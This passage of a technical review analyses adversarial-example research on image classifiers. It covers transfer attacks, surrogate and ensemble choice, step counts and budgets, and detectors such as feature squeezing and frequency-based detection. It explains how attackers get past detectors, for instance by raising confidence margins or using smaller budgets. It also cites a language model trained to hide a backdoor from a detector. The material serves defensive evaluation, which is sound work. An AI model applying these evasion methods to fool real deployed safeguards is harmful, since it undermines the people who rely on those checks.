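FGSM fools the target but not the surrogate, while PGD fools the surrogate but not the target. Each extra PGD step makes the sample more effective on the surrogate and less effective on the target, because PGD exploits the surrogate's 8ab term, which the target lacks.

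*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) makes this argument more generally, in terms of interactions, which measure how much the effect of changing one pixel depends on changes to the others, as the 8ab term does here. The paper proves that a multi-step attack produces larger interactions than a single step of the same total length. Earlier experiments had linked larger interactions to worse transfer.

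#### The same comparison in 2026

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2026 benchmark. They made all samples on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, and gave each iterative attack ten steps of 1.6/255. They tested the samples on 12 other models, seven undefended and five defended. VGG-16 is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, while ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

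| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Average of the 12 other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.6% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 65.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 90.4% |

The averages in the benchmark's own tables include the surrogate, which makes iterative attacks look better at transfer than they are. In those tables, FGSM averages 30.3% and I-FGSM 27.7%, a gap of 2.6 points. The table above excludes the surrogate, and the gap is seven points.

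The benchmark also counts every wrong answer as a success, even if the target would have misclassified the unaltered image. On one adversarially trained target, the gradient-based attacks all scored between 39.7% (the otherwise weak I-FGSM) and 49.7%. Mistakes the target would have made without an attack probably account for much of these scores.

#### When extra steps help

Wu, Zhu and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018). They compared FGSM with five steps of the iterative attack at a budget of 15, using images that all their models classified correctly. Among six ImageNet classifiers, the iterative attack transferred better in 22 of 30 pairs. From one DenseNet to a larger one, it succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 38.5% for FGSM. In the other eight pairs, the attacks were generated on VGG networks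 and tested on ResNets or DenseNets. Extra steps therefore helped most when the surrogate resembled the target.

The step size may explain part of the disagreement. In the 2026 benchmark, the ten steps add up to exactly the budget. A pixel that moves up seven times and down three times ends 6.4/255 from where it started, while FGSM moves it by the full 16/255. FGSM therefore makes larger changes under the same budget. Wu and colleagues used steps of 5, so a pixel could reach the limit in three of its five steps. None of these studies separated the effects of overfitting and unused budget.

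A more recent experiment gives stronger evidence of overfitting. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, made samples on a VGG-16 network and tested them on four older kinds of classifier, including decision trees and SVMs. These classifiers received counts of the edge directions in each small region of the image instead of pixels. FGSM reduced their accuracy more than ten-step PGD did in every case. At the smaller of the two budgets, 4/255, PGD's steps of 2/255 could take any pixel to the limit within four steps, so unused budget is a less likely explanation for its weaker results. The experiment measured accuracy on altered versions of the classifiers' own training images, which may have inflated the drops, but this affected both attacks.

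*LGV* (2022) reports that transfer from an ordinary surrogate kept rising until about 50 steps of I-FGSM for every target tested. With the paper's improved surrogate, success against two Inception networks was already falling by that point.

### Keeping the attack from fitting one model

In the benchmark, adding momentum to I-FGSM raised the average success rate on other models from 21.7% to 33.1% with the same perturbation budget and number of steps. Momentum may reduce overfitting by smoothing out the surrogate's local irregularities. It also keeps later steps from reversing earlier changes to a pixel, so the attack probably uses more of the budget.

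Wu and colleagues traced poor transfer to roughness in the surrogate's loss. A one-feature example shows the problem. Suppose the loss is

L(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x).

An attacker who wants to increase the loss x + 0.1 sin(100x) should raise x, since the sine term adds a ripple that never changes the loss by more than 0.1. But the slope, 1 + 10 cos(100x), ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative at almost half of all inputs, where following it would lower x. If the attacker averages the slope over one full ripple, a distance of about 0.063, the cosine cancels out and leaves 1. Another model is likely to have different ripples, but it may share the broad upward slope.

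Their attack does this for images by averaging the gradient over randomly shifted copies of the input:

G(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇L(x + ξᵢ),

where each ξᵢ is a small random change and m is the number of copies. They report that this improved transfer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that it can be combined with momentum.

GRA, a later attack in the benchmark, also averages gradients from nearby points, and it penalises changes whose sign keeps flipping between steps. It fools the surrogate slightly less often than I-FGSM does, but it fools VGG-16 more than twice as often. Both attacks take ten steps, but GRA uses more computation because each of its steps requires several gradients.

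Several other attacks search for a flat peak in the loss, where all nearby inputs also have a high loss. The target model's peak may be in a slightly different place, and a sample on a flat peak is more likely to remain adversarial after the shift. MEF, the best gradient-based attack in the benchmark, works this way and averages 75.7% on the other models.

The attacker can also vary the image. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so changes that depend on exact pixel positions no longer help consistently. OPS applies a range of transformations and random perturbations, and had the highest success rate in the table. Both build on MI-FGSM, so their results include the benefit of momentum. OPS also fooled the surrogate about as often as I-FGSM did, so an attack can transfer well without fooling the surrogate less often.

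### Why targeted attacks run for hundreds of steps

Early experiments suggested that targeted samples hardly transfer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes tests in which a competing team ran ten-step targeted attacks on single surrogate models. The samples lowered the accuracy of other models, but those models predicted the chosen class close to 0% of the time.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) credits work from 2021 with showing that the ten steps used in earlier evaluations were too few. With enough steps, even I-FGSM combined with simple transfer methods did well. Results improved further with a simpler loss, in which the attacker maximises the raw score of the chosen class instead of minimising the cross-entropy, whose slope can shrink almost to zero.

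*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) gives results for this loss after 20, 100 and 300 steps, all with momentum and input variation. The success rate rose from 31.4% to 64.0% and then 71.8% for one pair of models, and from 3.1% to 8.6% and then 10.9% for another. Most of the gain came by step 100.

Adding attack steps does little on its own to improve transfer. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports targeted attacks generated on ResNet-50 and tested on Inception v3, all using a loss based on the classifier's raw scores. Admix blends a small part of an image from another class into the input, and reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) searches for an optimum around which the loss changes little.

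| Attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Random resizing | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Admix | 1.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Admix with RAP | 0.6% | 14.6% | 16.5% | 17.1% |

RAP seems to make Admix worse at ten steps but more than doubles Admix's success rate at 100 steps, so a comparison at ten steps would have ranked them incorrectly. The gains level off for most of these methods by about 300 steps, the number Wang and colleagues use for targeted attacks.

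### Raising the confidence margin

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested how the margin κ affects transfer. They trained two MNIST classifiers, each on half of the training data, and used their L2 attack to make adversarial samples against one of them. They kept the models and the attack fixed and raised κ from 0 to 40. The share of samples that also fooled the second model rose linearly until κ reached 20 and then stayed near 100%.

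Carlini and Wagner repeated the test on a target with defensive distillation, a training method meant to resist attack. Transfer again reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. The attacker never used the distilled model's gradients, which were so small that earlier attacks relying on them had failed. They recommend that anyone proposing a defence test it against high-confidence samples generated on an undefended model.

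The test did not hold the size of the change fixed. The L2 attack has no budget, so it can move further from the original image to reach a higher margin. The improvement in transfer could therefore come from the larger change, the higher confidence or both. In the curved-score example, the budget was fixed and PGD's rising confidence on the surrogate made transfer worse, so a high margin on a surrogate does not guarantee transfer.

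### Choosing surrogates

An attacker with several surrogates can attack them together. The ensemble attack that Wu and colleagues describe maximises

L(w₁f₁(x′) + … + w_Q f_Q(x′), y),

where f₁ to f_Q are the surrogates' outputs and the weights add up to 1. The attack averages the outputs before computing the loss, and the order can matter. Recall the two invented samples from the discussion of variance. Sample A had losses of 2.0 and 2.2 on the first two surrogates, and sample B had 5.0 and 0.4. The average loss is 2.1 for A and 2.7 for B, so an attacker who averaged losses would still choose B, which fools only one model.

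Averaging the probabilities changes the attacker's choice from sample B to sample A, which fools both surrogates. On A, the surrogates assign probabilities of 0.14 and 0.11 to the correct class, which average 0.12 and give a loss of 2.1. On B, the probabilities are 0.007 and 0.67, which average 0.34 and give a loss of 1.1.

The competition team whose single-surrogate attacks had failed built a targeted attack on an ensemble, concentrating on the models hardest to fool, and came third in the targeted contest. *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) also reports that multi-step samples made on an ensemble transfer rather easily. The 2016 paper by Kurakin and colleagues had concluded that models get some indirect protection against black-box attacks because iterative samples transfer poorly. The ensemble results show that this protection depended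 on the attacker using a single surrogate and a basic method.

The surrogates do not have to be trained separately. *LGV* continues training one network for ten more epochs and saves its weights four times per epoch, which gives 40 versions for less than 7.7% of the computation used in the original training. Five extra epochs gave similar results for most targets.

The attacker's choice of surrogate can matter as much as the number of surrogates. Transfer is not symmetric. Wu and colleagues found that iterative samples made on a DenseNet fooled a VGG network 58.7% of the time, but samples made on that VGG network fooled the DenseNet only 15.9% of the time. A symmetric similarity score cannot explain this difference.

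Accurate surrogates with fewer parameters tended to transfer better than larger ones. On MNIST, with FGSM and a fixed budget, samples from a network without hidden layers fooled deeper networks 63% to 64% of the time, while samples from a network with eight hidden layers fooled the others only 29% to 31% of the time. The pattern had exceptions on CIFAR-10, but Demontis's group also found that simpler models usually make better surrogates.

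### How much the budget matters

When Kurakin and colleagues raised the budget from 8 to 16 with the same two copies of Inception v3, the number of samples that fooled the surrogate rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the other copy rose by more than 20%. A larger budget therefore helps a transfer attacker even when it no longer helps on the surrogate.

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, report that the perturbation budget barely affects attack success rates on medical images. They tested seven attacks on four medical image collections, with four convolutional networks and three transformers. When they raised the budget from 2/255, which is almost invisible, to 32/255, which is clearly visible, the average success rate on convolutional targets other than the surrogate rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. On transformers, it stayed between 91.4%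 and 92.8%.

These figures may be weak evidence of how well the attacks work. The researchers used networks trained on ImageNet without training them further on medical images, and they do not report accuracy on unaltered images. Three of the collections have five, seven and nine classes. A model that guessed at random would be wrong 80%, 86% or 89% of the time without any attack, and under the study's scoring each error would count as a successful attack.

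The comparison of methods suggests the same problem. The six medical attacks that each used a single surrogate all succeeded on other models between 80.5% and 81.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues found large differences between several of the same methods on ImageNet, where I-FGSM averaged 21.7% on the other models and VMI-FGSM averaged 48.8%. The seventh medical attack, an ensemble, reached 92.3%. But it combined gradients from all the surrogates in an architectural family and then attacked models from that family, so the ensemble appears to have included the target, which was meant to be unknown.

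Curl and colleagues rightly argue that researchers should report image quality alongside the success rate. Two attacks with the same success rate can differ greatly in how visible they are. The paper's evidence that success is almost independent of the budget is much weaker, because it depends on an uncertain baseline.

#### Tests at a smaller budget

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, criticise the usual perturbation budget of 16/255. They argue that a change of that size may damage the image enough to confuse many models, even if the models share no particular weakness. An untargeted test would count errors caused by this distortion as transfer.

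They therefore repeated the tests with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and also ran targeted attacks. They used 500 images that every model classified correctly, so ordinary mistakes could not count as successes. The surrogate was a standard ResNet-50, and the targets were three other undefended models. The table gives average success rates on those targets. BFA is an attack on the network's internal features.

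| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

At a budget of 4/255, the best of the seven attacks succeeded on only about 14% of images. All seven still fooled the surrogate at least 94% of the time in the untargeted test, so the drop in success came from worse transfer, not from a failure to optimise. BFA was slightly ahead of MEF at the larger budget but behind it at the smaller one.

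This strongly supports testing at several budgets, but it does not prove that most success at 16/255 is plain distortion. In the linear formula, a quarter of the budget gives a quarter of the effect even when the surrogate's and target's gradients are well aligned, so real transfer would also fall. PGD had the same maximum change per pixel as OPS but fooled the targets only 6.2% of the time, compared with 71.9% for OPS, so the budget alone cannot explain OPS's success. Random noise at 16/255 on the same images would test for distortion more directly.

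The targeted results support the same conclusion. OPS produced the chosen class 11.7% of the time at 16/255 on a task with 1,000 classes, a rate that general damage to the image is very unlikely to reach. The paper lists ten steps for its targeted attacks, whereas researchers normally use 300, so its low targeted rates may partly reflect too little optimisation.

Changing the surrogate had an even larger effect than changing the attack. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues made the samples on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, plain PGD averaged 78.5% against undefended models at 16/255, which was higher than OPS achieved from the standard ResNet-50. They cite this as evidence that the usual test depends too much on its settings. An attacker could also use the result to choose a surrogate.

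Architecture did not explain which models shared weaknesses. At 4/255, PGD samples made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, and samples made on the adversarially trained model fooled the standard one 5.6% of the time. None of the seven attacks succeeded more than 6.4% of the time in either direction.

Between two adversarially trained models, the sophisticated attacks lost their advantage. At 4/255, PGD averaged a 5.8% success rate and OPS 5.9%. These rates are low partly because the targets were hard to fool even directly. For example, PGD samples from the hardened Swin-B fooled a hardened ViT 13.6% of the time. With full knowledge of that ViT, PGD succeeded 42.0% of the time, about three times as often.

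#### Transfer between purifiers

Wang, Zheng and colleagues found much stronger transfer between purifiers, which are meant to remove adversarial changes from an image before a classifier sees it. They ran PGD through one purifier and its classifier, averaging over five random passes at each step because the purifier's output varies. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the samples succeeded an average of 80.4% of the time against eight other purifiers, including blurring filters and image compression.

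The attacker in this test had the exact classifier used behind the target purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept the classifier fixed to isolate transfer between purifiers, and they note that weak purifiers still made poor surrogates for strong ones. The result therefore shows that keeping the purifier secret may give little protection when the attacker knows the classifier. The experiment did not test an attacker who had to guess both.

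To explain why defences share weaknesses, the researchers mark each pixel of an image as sensitive in one direction, sensitive in the other or insensitive, and compare the resulting maps. Adversarially trained models with different architectures had similar maps, with the sensitive pixels concentrated on meaningful parts of the image. Undefended models had noisy maps that agreed much less. A similar procedure handles purifiers with no usable gradient by measuring how their output reacts to random changes. The researchers suggest choosing a surrogate with few sensitive pixels, so that the target is less likely to remove the changes that matter.

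### Estimating risk from a set of surrogates

A defender cannot test a model against transfer attacks from every surrogate an attacker might use. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose testing a small set of surrogates chosen by similarity to the defended model. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' internal responses to the same inputs and gives a score between 0 and 1.

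The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the CKA score between the defended model and each candidate surrogate.
2. Choose at least one surrogate with high similarity and at least one with low similarity, and more than two in total. Five or more would be better.
3. Make adversarial samples on each surrogate and measure how many fool the defended model.
4. Use regression, a statistical method for fitting a trend to data, to estimate the risk from the results.

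Cox and Bunzel suggest treating similarity scores of at least 0.55 as high and scores of at most 0.35 as low. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other, with a median of about 0.45, so only candidates near the ends of that range qualify. They expect similar surrogates to expose more of the weaknesses they share with the target, and dissimilar surrogates to reveal weaknesses that the similar ones miss.

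The paper contains no experiments, so the accuracy of the resulting estimates is unknown. It also does not specify the regression, and its thresholds, which come from convolutional networks, may not suit transformers. Its argument that full testing is infeasible relies partly on a result about training a simple classifier on data with outliers, which is a different problem from finding every altered input that fools a trained model. The more basic point, that nobody can test all possible surrogates, does not depend on that result.

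CKA also leaves out much of what affects transfer in the experiments above. It gives the same score in both directions, but samples can transfer well from one model to another and badly in reverse. It does not depend on the attack, the number of steps or the budget, although reducing only the budget from 16/255 to 4/255 cut the success rate of OPS from 71.9% to 14.3%. A defender would have to repeat the tests over a range of attacks and budgets, and a better surrogate could still exceed the highest success rate observed.

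## Experiments on automatic detection

A sample that transfers to the target must still pass any detector the target's operator runs. Some detectors look for traces of the alteration in the input, some for unusual activity inside the network, and some for answers that change too easily when the input changes. A stronger attack can leave a larger trace and produce a more stable answer, so whether it is easier to detect depends on what the detector measures.

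### What detectors of single inputs measure

A detector can examine the input without running the classifier. Small changes spread over an image are hard to find pixel by pixel, but they can stand out after a Fourier transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of waves. Slow waves describe broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves describe fine detail. Suppose an attacker changes a row of four equal pixels from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.53, 0.47, 0.53, 0.47). Each pixel changes by 0.03 and the average brightness stays the same, but the magnitude of the fastest wave rises from 0 to 0.12. *SpectralDefense* (2021) applies this transform to the image or to the network's feature maps, the grids of activations that a convolutional network computes from the image.

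Other detectors compare an input's activations with those of normal inputs. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the activations lie from the average for a class, allowing for how much that class varies. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbouring examples grows with distance from the input. The iCub robot's rule for rejecting images was a simpler detector of this kind, also based on distances between features.

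Stability detectors alter the input and check whether the prediction changes. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) compares the network's prediction on an image with its prediction on a simplified copy, which has fewer colour levels or smoother pixels. For example, a detector for the linear filter g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.5 could round every feature to the nearest 0.25 and raise an alarm if the score changes by more than 0.2. As before, the filter accepts inputs with a negative score, and the features must stay between 0 and 1.

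| Input | Features | Score | Score after rounding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Altered, budget 0.12 | (0.38, 0.32, 0.00) | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Altered, budget 0.15 | (0.35, 0.35, 0.00) | −0.15 | −0.25 | 0.10 |

The detector catches the sample just past the boundary because rounding undoes the attack, but it misses the sample that goes further because that one stays on the wrong side after rounding.

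A related method attacks the submitted input again and counts the steps needed to change its label. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, explain that this relies on adversarial samples lying close to the decision boundary, where a small perturbation changes the label. They use the same weakness to recover an altered image's correct label. They report that recovery remains difficult for samples that black-box attacks leave far from the boundary, and for targeted samples whose target class the network originally assigned a low probability.

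### What the attacker knows about the detector

In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner distinguished three attackers. The first is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier. The second knows the type of detector but not its parameters, so they train their own version on similar data and hope that their samples transfer. The third knows the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and can look for samples that fool both.

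The fully informed attacker got past all ten detectors, and the unaware attacker got past some of them. A detector that catches unaware attackers but not fully informed ones may still be useful if its parameters stay secret, but that depends on how well adversarial samples transfer between detectors.

*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a detection accuracy of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. Feature squeezing also detected samples from FGSM and several other attacks. But as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, these results apply to an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

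*Feature Squeezing*, the original paper on the method, also tests an attacker who knows about the detector. An earlier study had defeated one version of the method, but it let the attacker change any pixel by any amount. When *Feature Squeezing* limited each pixel change to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, a common limit for MNIST, the attack succeeded 0% of the time when targeted and 1% when untargeted. The paper tested only one such attack under this limit, and a better one might succeed.

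The paper also suggests choosing the squeezing settings at random. An attacker who knows the method would then not know exactly which transformation the detector will apply, making them less like a fully informed attacker and more like a partly informed one.

### Attacks that leave a larger trace

The clearest evidence that a larger budget makes detection easier comes from *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021). They trained simple classifiers to recognise AutoAttack samples from the magnitudes of their frequency components. One detector used only the image, and the other used the target network's feature maps. The paper calls them black-box and white-box detectors, but here the terms describe the detector's access to the network, not the attacker's.

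At a budget of 8/255, the image-only detector caught every successful attack on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% of those on ImageNet. These figures appear in the paper's abstract as detection accuracy, but they don't account for false alarms. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the reported miss rates and F1 scores, assuming the tests used equal numbers of altered and normal images. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

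| Budget | CIFAR-10: attacks caught | CIFAR-10: false positives | ImageNet: attacks caught | ImageNet: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 4% | 99.3% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 99.7% | 13% | 91.3% | 45% |
| 2/255 | 94.7% | 28% | 72.0% | 67% |
| 1/255 | 77.3% | 41% | 56.3% | 55% |
| 0.5/255 | 53.3% | 41% | 58.0% | 55% |

At 1/255 on ImageNet, the detector flagged altered images about as often as normal ones, so it was close to guessing. Even its best ImageNet result would be hard to use. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among a million daily inputs, it would catch about 99 attacks but raise about 290,000 false alarms. The feature-map detector did much better at this budget, catching 98.7% of attacks with a false positive rate of about 5%, but it would still raise about 50,000 false alarms a day.

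A smaller budget makes an attack harder to detect but can also make it less likely to fool the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the share of attempts that fooled the classifier and passed the image-only detector rose from 0% at 8/255 to 11.3% at 1/255. It then fell to 5.8% at 0.5/255, where AutoAttack fooled the classifier only 12.3% of the time. On ImageNet, AutoAttack still fooled the classifier 99.9% of the time at 1/255, and 43.6% of all attempts also passed the detector. A white-box attacker can therefore gain by using less than the permitted budget, without otherwise adapting the attack to the detector.

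#### Which part of AutoAttack the detector recognises

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in order, trying each one only on images where the previous ones failed. On an undefended network, the first attack, a version of PGD, probably succeeds on nearly every image, so these results mostly measure how well PGD is detected.

Lorenz and colleagues also tested the four attacks separately at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the image-only detector had F1 scores of 94 and 91 out of 100 on the two versions of PGD, 64 on Square Attack and 60 on FAB. With equal numbers of altered and normal images, a detector that flagged everything would score 67, so the last two results are poor. FAB looks for minimum-distance samples, which leave a smaller trace. Square Attack does not look for such samples, so the size of the change cannot be the only factor. On ImageNet, the detector scored 78 on Square Attack, close to its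 77 and 82 on the two versions of PGD.

LID and the Mahalanobis distance did badly on all four attacks, with F1 scores between 45 and 66 across the two datasets. One detector can therefore easily catch AutoAttack samples that another mostly misses.

#### Detection from changes to the network's weights

A more recent detector, from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), also caught iterative attacks more reliably than a single-step attack. It makes thousands of small random changes to the network's weights and records how the loss on each input varies. Two normal pictures of aeroplanes tend to depend on the same features, such as wings, so their losses rise and fall together. If the network calls an altered image an aeroplane for other reasons, its loss should correlate less with the losses on trusted aeroplane images.

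On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the detection AUROC was 0.880 for FGSM, 0.888 for Square Attack, 0.972 for AutoAttack and 0.982 for PGD. Keenan and colleagues describe detection as particularly good for stronger attacks. This may be because those attacks put more effort into optimisation, but the paper does not give the budgets for this test, and the four attacks also differ in method. Any FGSM samples that failed to fool the network may have looked normal to the detector because the network was still processing them normally.

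The test also used a version of the detector that receives all the test inputs at once and can compare them. The researchers suggest that part of this version's advantage comes from altered inputs that share an internal mechanism and form clusters. A service that receives one attack among ten thousand normal images would have no such cluster. Computation is another obstacle, because the method takes about 0.12 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor with 2,000 sets of altered weights. However, the researchers found that about 250 sets worked nearly as well for detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training.

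None of these four attacks was designed with the detector in mind. The paper does test a language model trained to hide a backdoor, and the detector separated triggered prompts from normal ones perfectly. But the model was trained to hide the backdoor from a different detector, based on the Mahalanobis distance, so this result does not show how well the new detector would work against an attacker who targets it.

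### Attacks that produce a more stable answer

Sharma and Chen (2018) got the opposite result with feature squeezing when they raised the confidence margin κ in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*. They set the detector to flag at most 5% of normal images and attacked 100 images from each of two datasets. They counted an attack as successful only if the sample fooled the network and passed the detector. The table gives their results for the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The sizes are averages over the successful samples.

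| Confidence margin κ | Success rate | L2 size of the change | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.24 |

As in the linear example, a sample well past the boundary stays misclassified after squeezing. Moving the sample that far takes a larger change, which is easier for an observer to notice, but this detector measures only the difference between the two predictions, not the size of the change.

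The attack's objective did not include the detector, so by Carlini and Wagner's definition the attacker was unaware of it. But the researchers raised the margin κ while checking the results against the detector, which a real attacker could do only with some access to it. An attacker who chose a high κ in advance, perhaps to improve transfer, would benefit without knowing that the detector existed.

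The choice of attack mattered as well as the margin. Sharma and Chen also tested EAD, a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that adds an L1 penalty and so tends to change fewer pixels by larger amounts. On MNIST with κ = 20, EAD succeeded 80% of the time and the Carlini-Wagner attack 15%, although the average L2 size of their changes was similar (2.8 and 2.5).

The MNIST results are weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 results that the detector fails against realistic attacks. On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 40 succeeded 87% of the time, but its largest pixel change averaged 0.83, far above the limit of 0.3 used in the original test. I-FGSM needed changes of 0.9, which visibly distorted the digits, to succeed every time. On CIFAR-10, I-FGSM succeeded every time with a largest pixel change of 0.07, or about 18/255, close to the limit that many transfer studies use.

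In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) report that local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) had problems when they used samples with different confidence levels, and that it was ineffective on samples made on a different network. A detector tested only on white-box samples may therefore miss the attacks an outsider is most likely to send.

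#### Hiding parts of the image

A 2025 detector produced a similar pattern when the attacker used more steps. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across the image and record the classifier's probabilities at each position. They measure its uncertainty as

H = (1/n) Σᵢ (−Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ),

where n is the number of positions and pᵢⱼ is the probability of class j with the square at position i. The detector flags the image if H exceeds a threshold, by default 0.1. Suppose there are two classes and two positions. If the classifier gives one class a probability of 0.99 at both positions, H is 0.08 and the image passes. If that probability falls to 0.6 at one position, H rises to 0.53 and the detector flags the image.

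The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The false positive rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report for a seven-by-seven-pixel square. The last column gives the detector's advantage, defined earlier as attacks caught minus false positives. DeepFool looks for changes that are small in distance, and JSMA looks for changes to a small number of pixels.

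| Attack | Attacks caught | False positives | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 92 points |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 80 points |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% | 71 points |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 52 points |
| APGD | 82% | 32% | 50 points |
| I-FGSM | 81% | 56% | 25 points |

The three iterative attacks that increase the loss within a fixed perturbation budget were the hardest to detect. The model's predictions on their samples stayed stable even with part of the image hidden, so the uncertainty scores were similar to those of normal images. DeepFool is also iterative, but it stops near the decision boundary, and the detector caught its samples easily. More computation therefore makes detection harder only if the attacker uses it to push samples further past the boundary.

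These rates are optimistic because Li and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each attack, which is why the false positive rates differ. An operator has to choose one threshold without knowing which attack will be used. The method also needs an accurate classifier. With a ResNet-18 that was 80.8% accurate instead of 96%, detection accuracy on PGD fell from 76% to 62%, because the classifier was also uncertain about many normal images. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

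### Separating budget, confidence and effort

The two most recent of these detectors give the sharpest contrast because both were tested on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Going from FGSM to PGD raised the AUROC of the detector based on weight changes from 0.880 to 0.982, but cut the occlusion detector's advantage from 71 points to 52. These opposite results are more likely due to what the detectors measure than to any difference in attack settings.

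| Study | What the detector measures | What increased | Detection became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Wave magnitudes | Budget | Easier |
| Keenan and colleagues | Response to weight changes | Mainly effort | Easier |
| Sharma and Chen | Stability after squeezing | Margin and size of change | Harder |
| Li and colleagues | Stability when parts are hidden | Mainly effort | Harder |

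Budget and confidence usually rise together, so separating them does not resolve the conflict by itself. PGD uses a larger budget to increase the loss, which tends to make the wrong answer more confident, and the Carlini-Wagner attack needs larger changes to reach a higher margin. In both experiments, the changes therefore grew and the wrong answers probably became more confident, yet detection improved in one and got worse in the other. Most of the conflict disappears when the kind of detector is also considered. A detector that looks for traces of an attack catches larger changes more easily, while one that looks for unstable answers is more likely to miss a confident wrong answer.

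No study here varied the budget and the margin independently on the same detectors. A direct test would fix the L2 size of the change and vary the margin, then do the reverse. Some results, such as the large gap between PGD and Square Attack on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, would still need another explanation.

Changes that help adversarial samples transfer can make them either harder or easier to detect. Raising κ helped samples transfer between MNIST networks and also helped them pass feature squeezing. But transfer to ImageNet models often needs a budget of 16/255, twice the largest that Lorenz and colleagues used to test their frequency detectors. Those detectors caught nearly every attack at 8/255. Whether they would catch the most effective transfer attacks, such as OPS, is unknown, because the detectors were trained on AutoAttack samples.

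An operator could run both kinds of detector and reject an input if either flags it. This would cover small-budget and high-confidence attacks better than either detector alone, but it would also produce more false alarms. On CIFAR-10, a frequency detector and a squeezing detector with false positive rates of 4% and 5% could together reject up to 9% of normal images. An attacker who knows about the detectors would look for samples that pass both.

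### A 2026 test with fully informed attackers

As noted earlier, a larger budget or more effort can never make a fully informed attacker's best attack easier to detect. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested a detector only against fully informed attackers, and its results seem at first to contradict this rule.

The detector reads the classifier's activations at four stages and compresses each set into a list of 128 numbers. It then measures how similar the four lists are and learns which patterns of similarity indicate an attack. The project mainly aimed to keep the detector working when the operator replaces the classifier. The old detector, left unchanged, averaged an AUROC of 0.299, meaning it usually ranked altered images as less suspicious than normal ones. Training a new detector from scratch raised this to 0.840. GraphRectify, which keeps the part of the old detector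 that compares the stages and retrains only its connection to the new classifier, reached 0.877.

All the final tests used an L∞ budget of 8/255 and attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. The table gives the AUROC averaged over three image datasets, three pairs of classifiers and five amounts of training data.

| Attack | Steps | New detector | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
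| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
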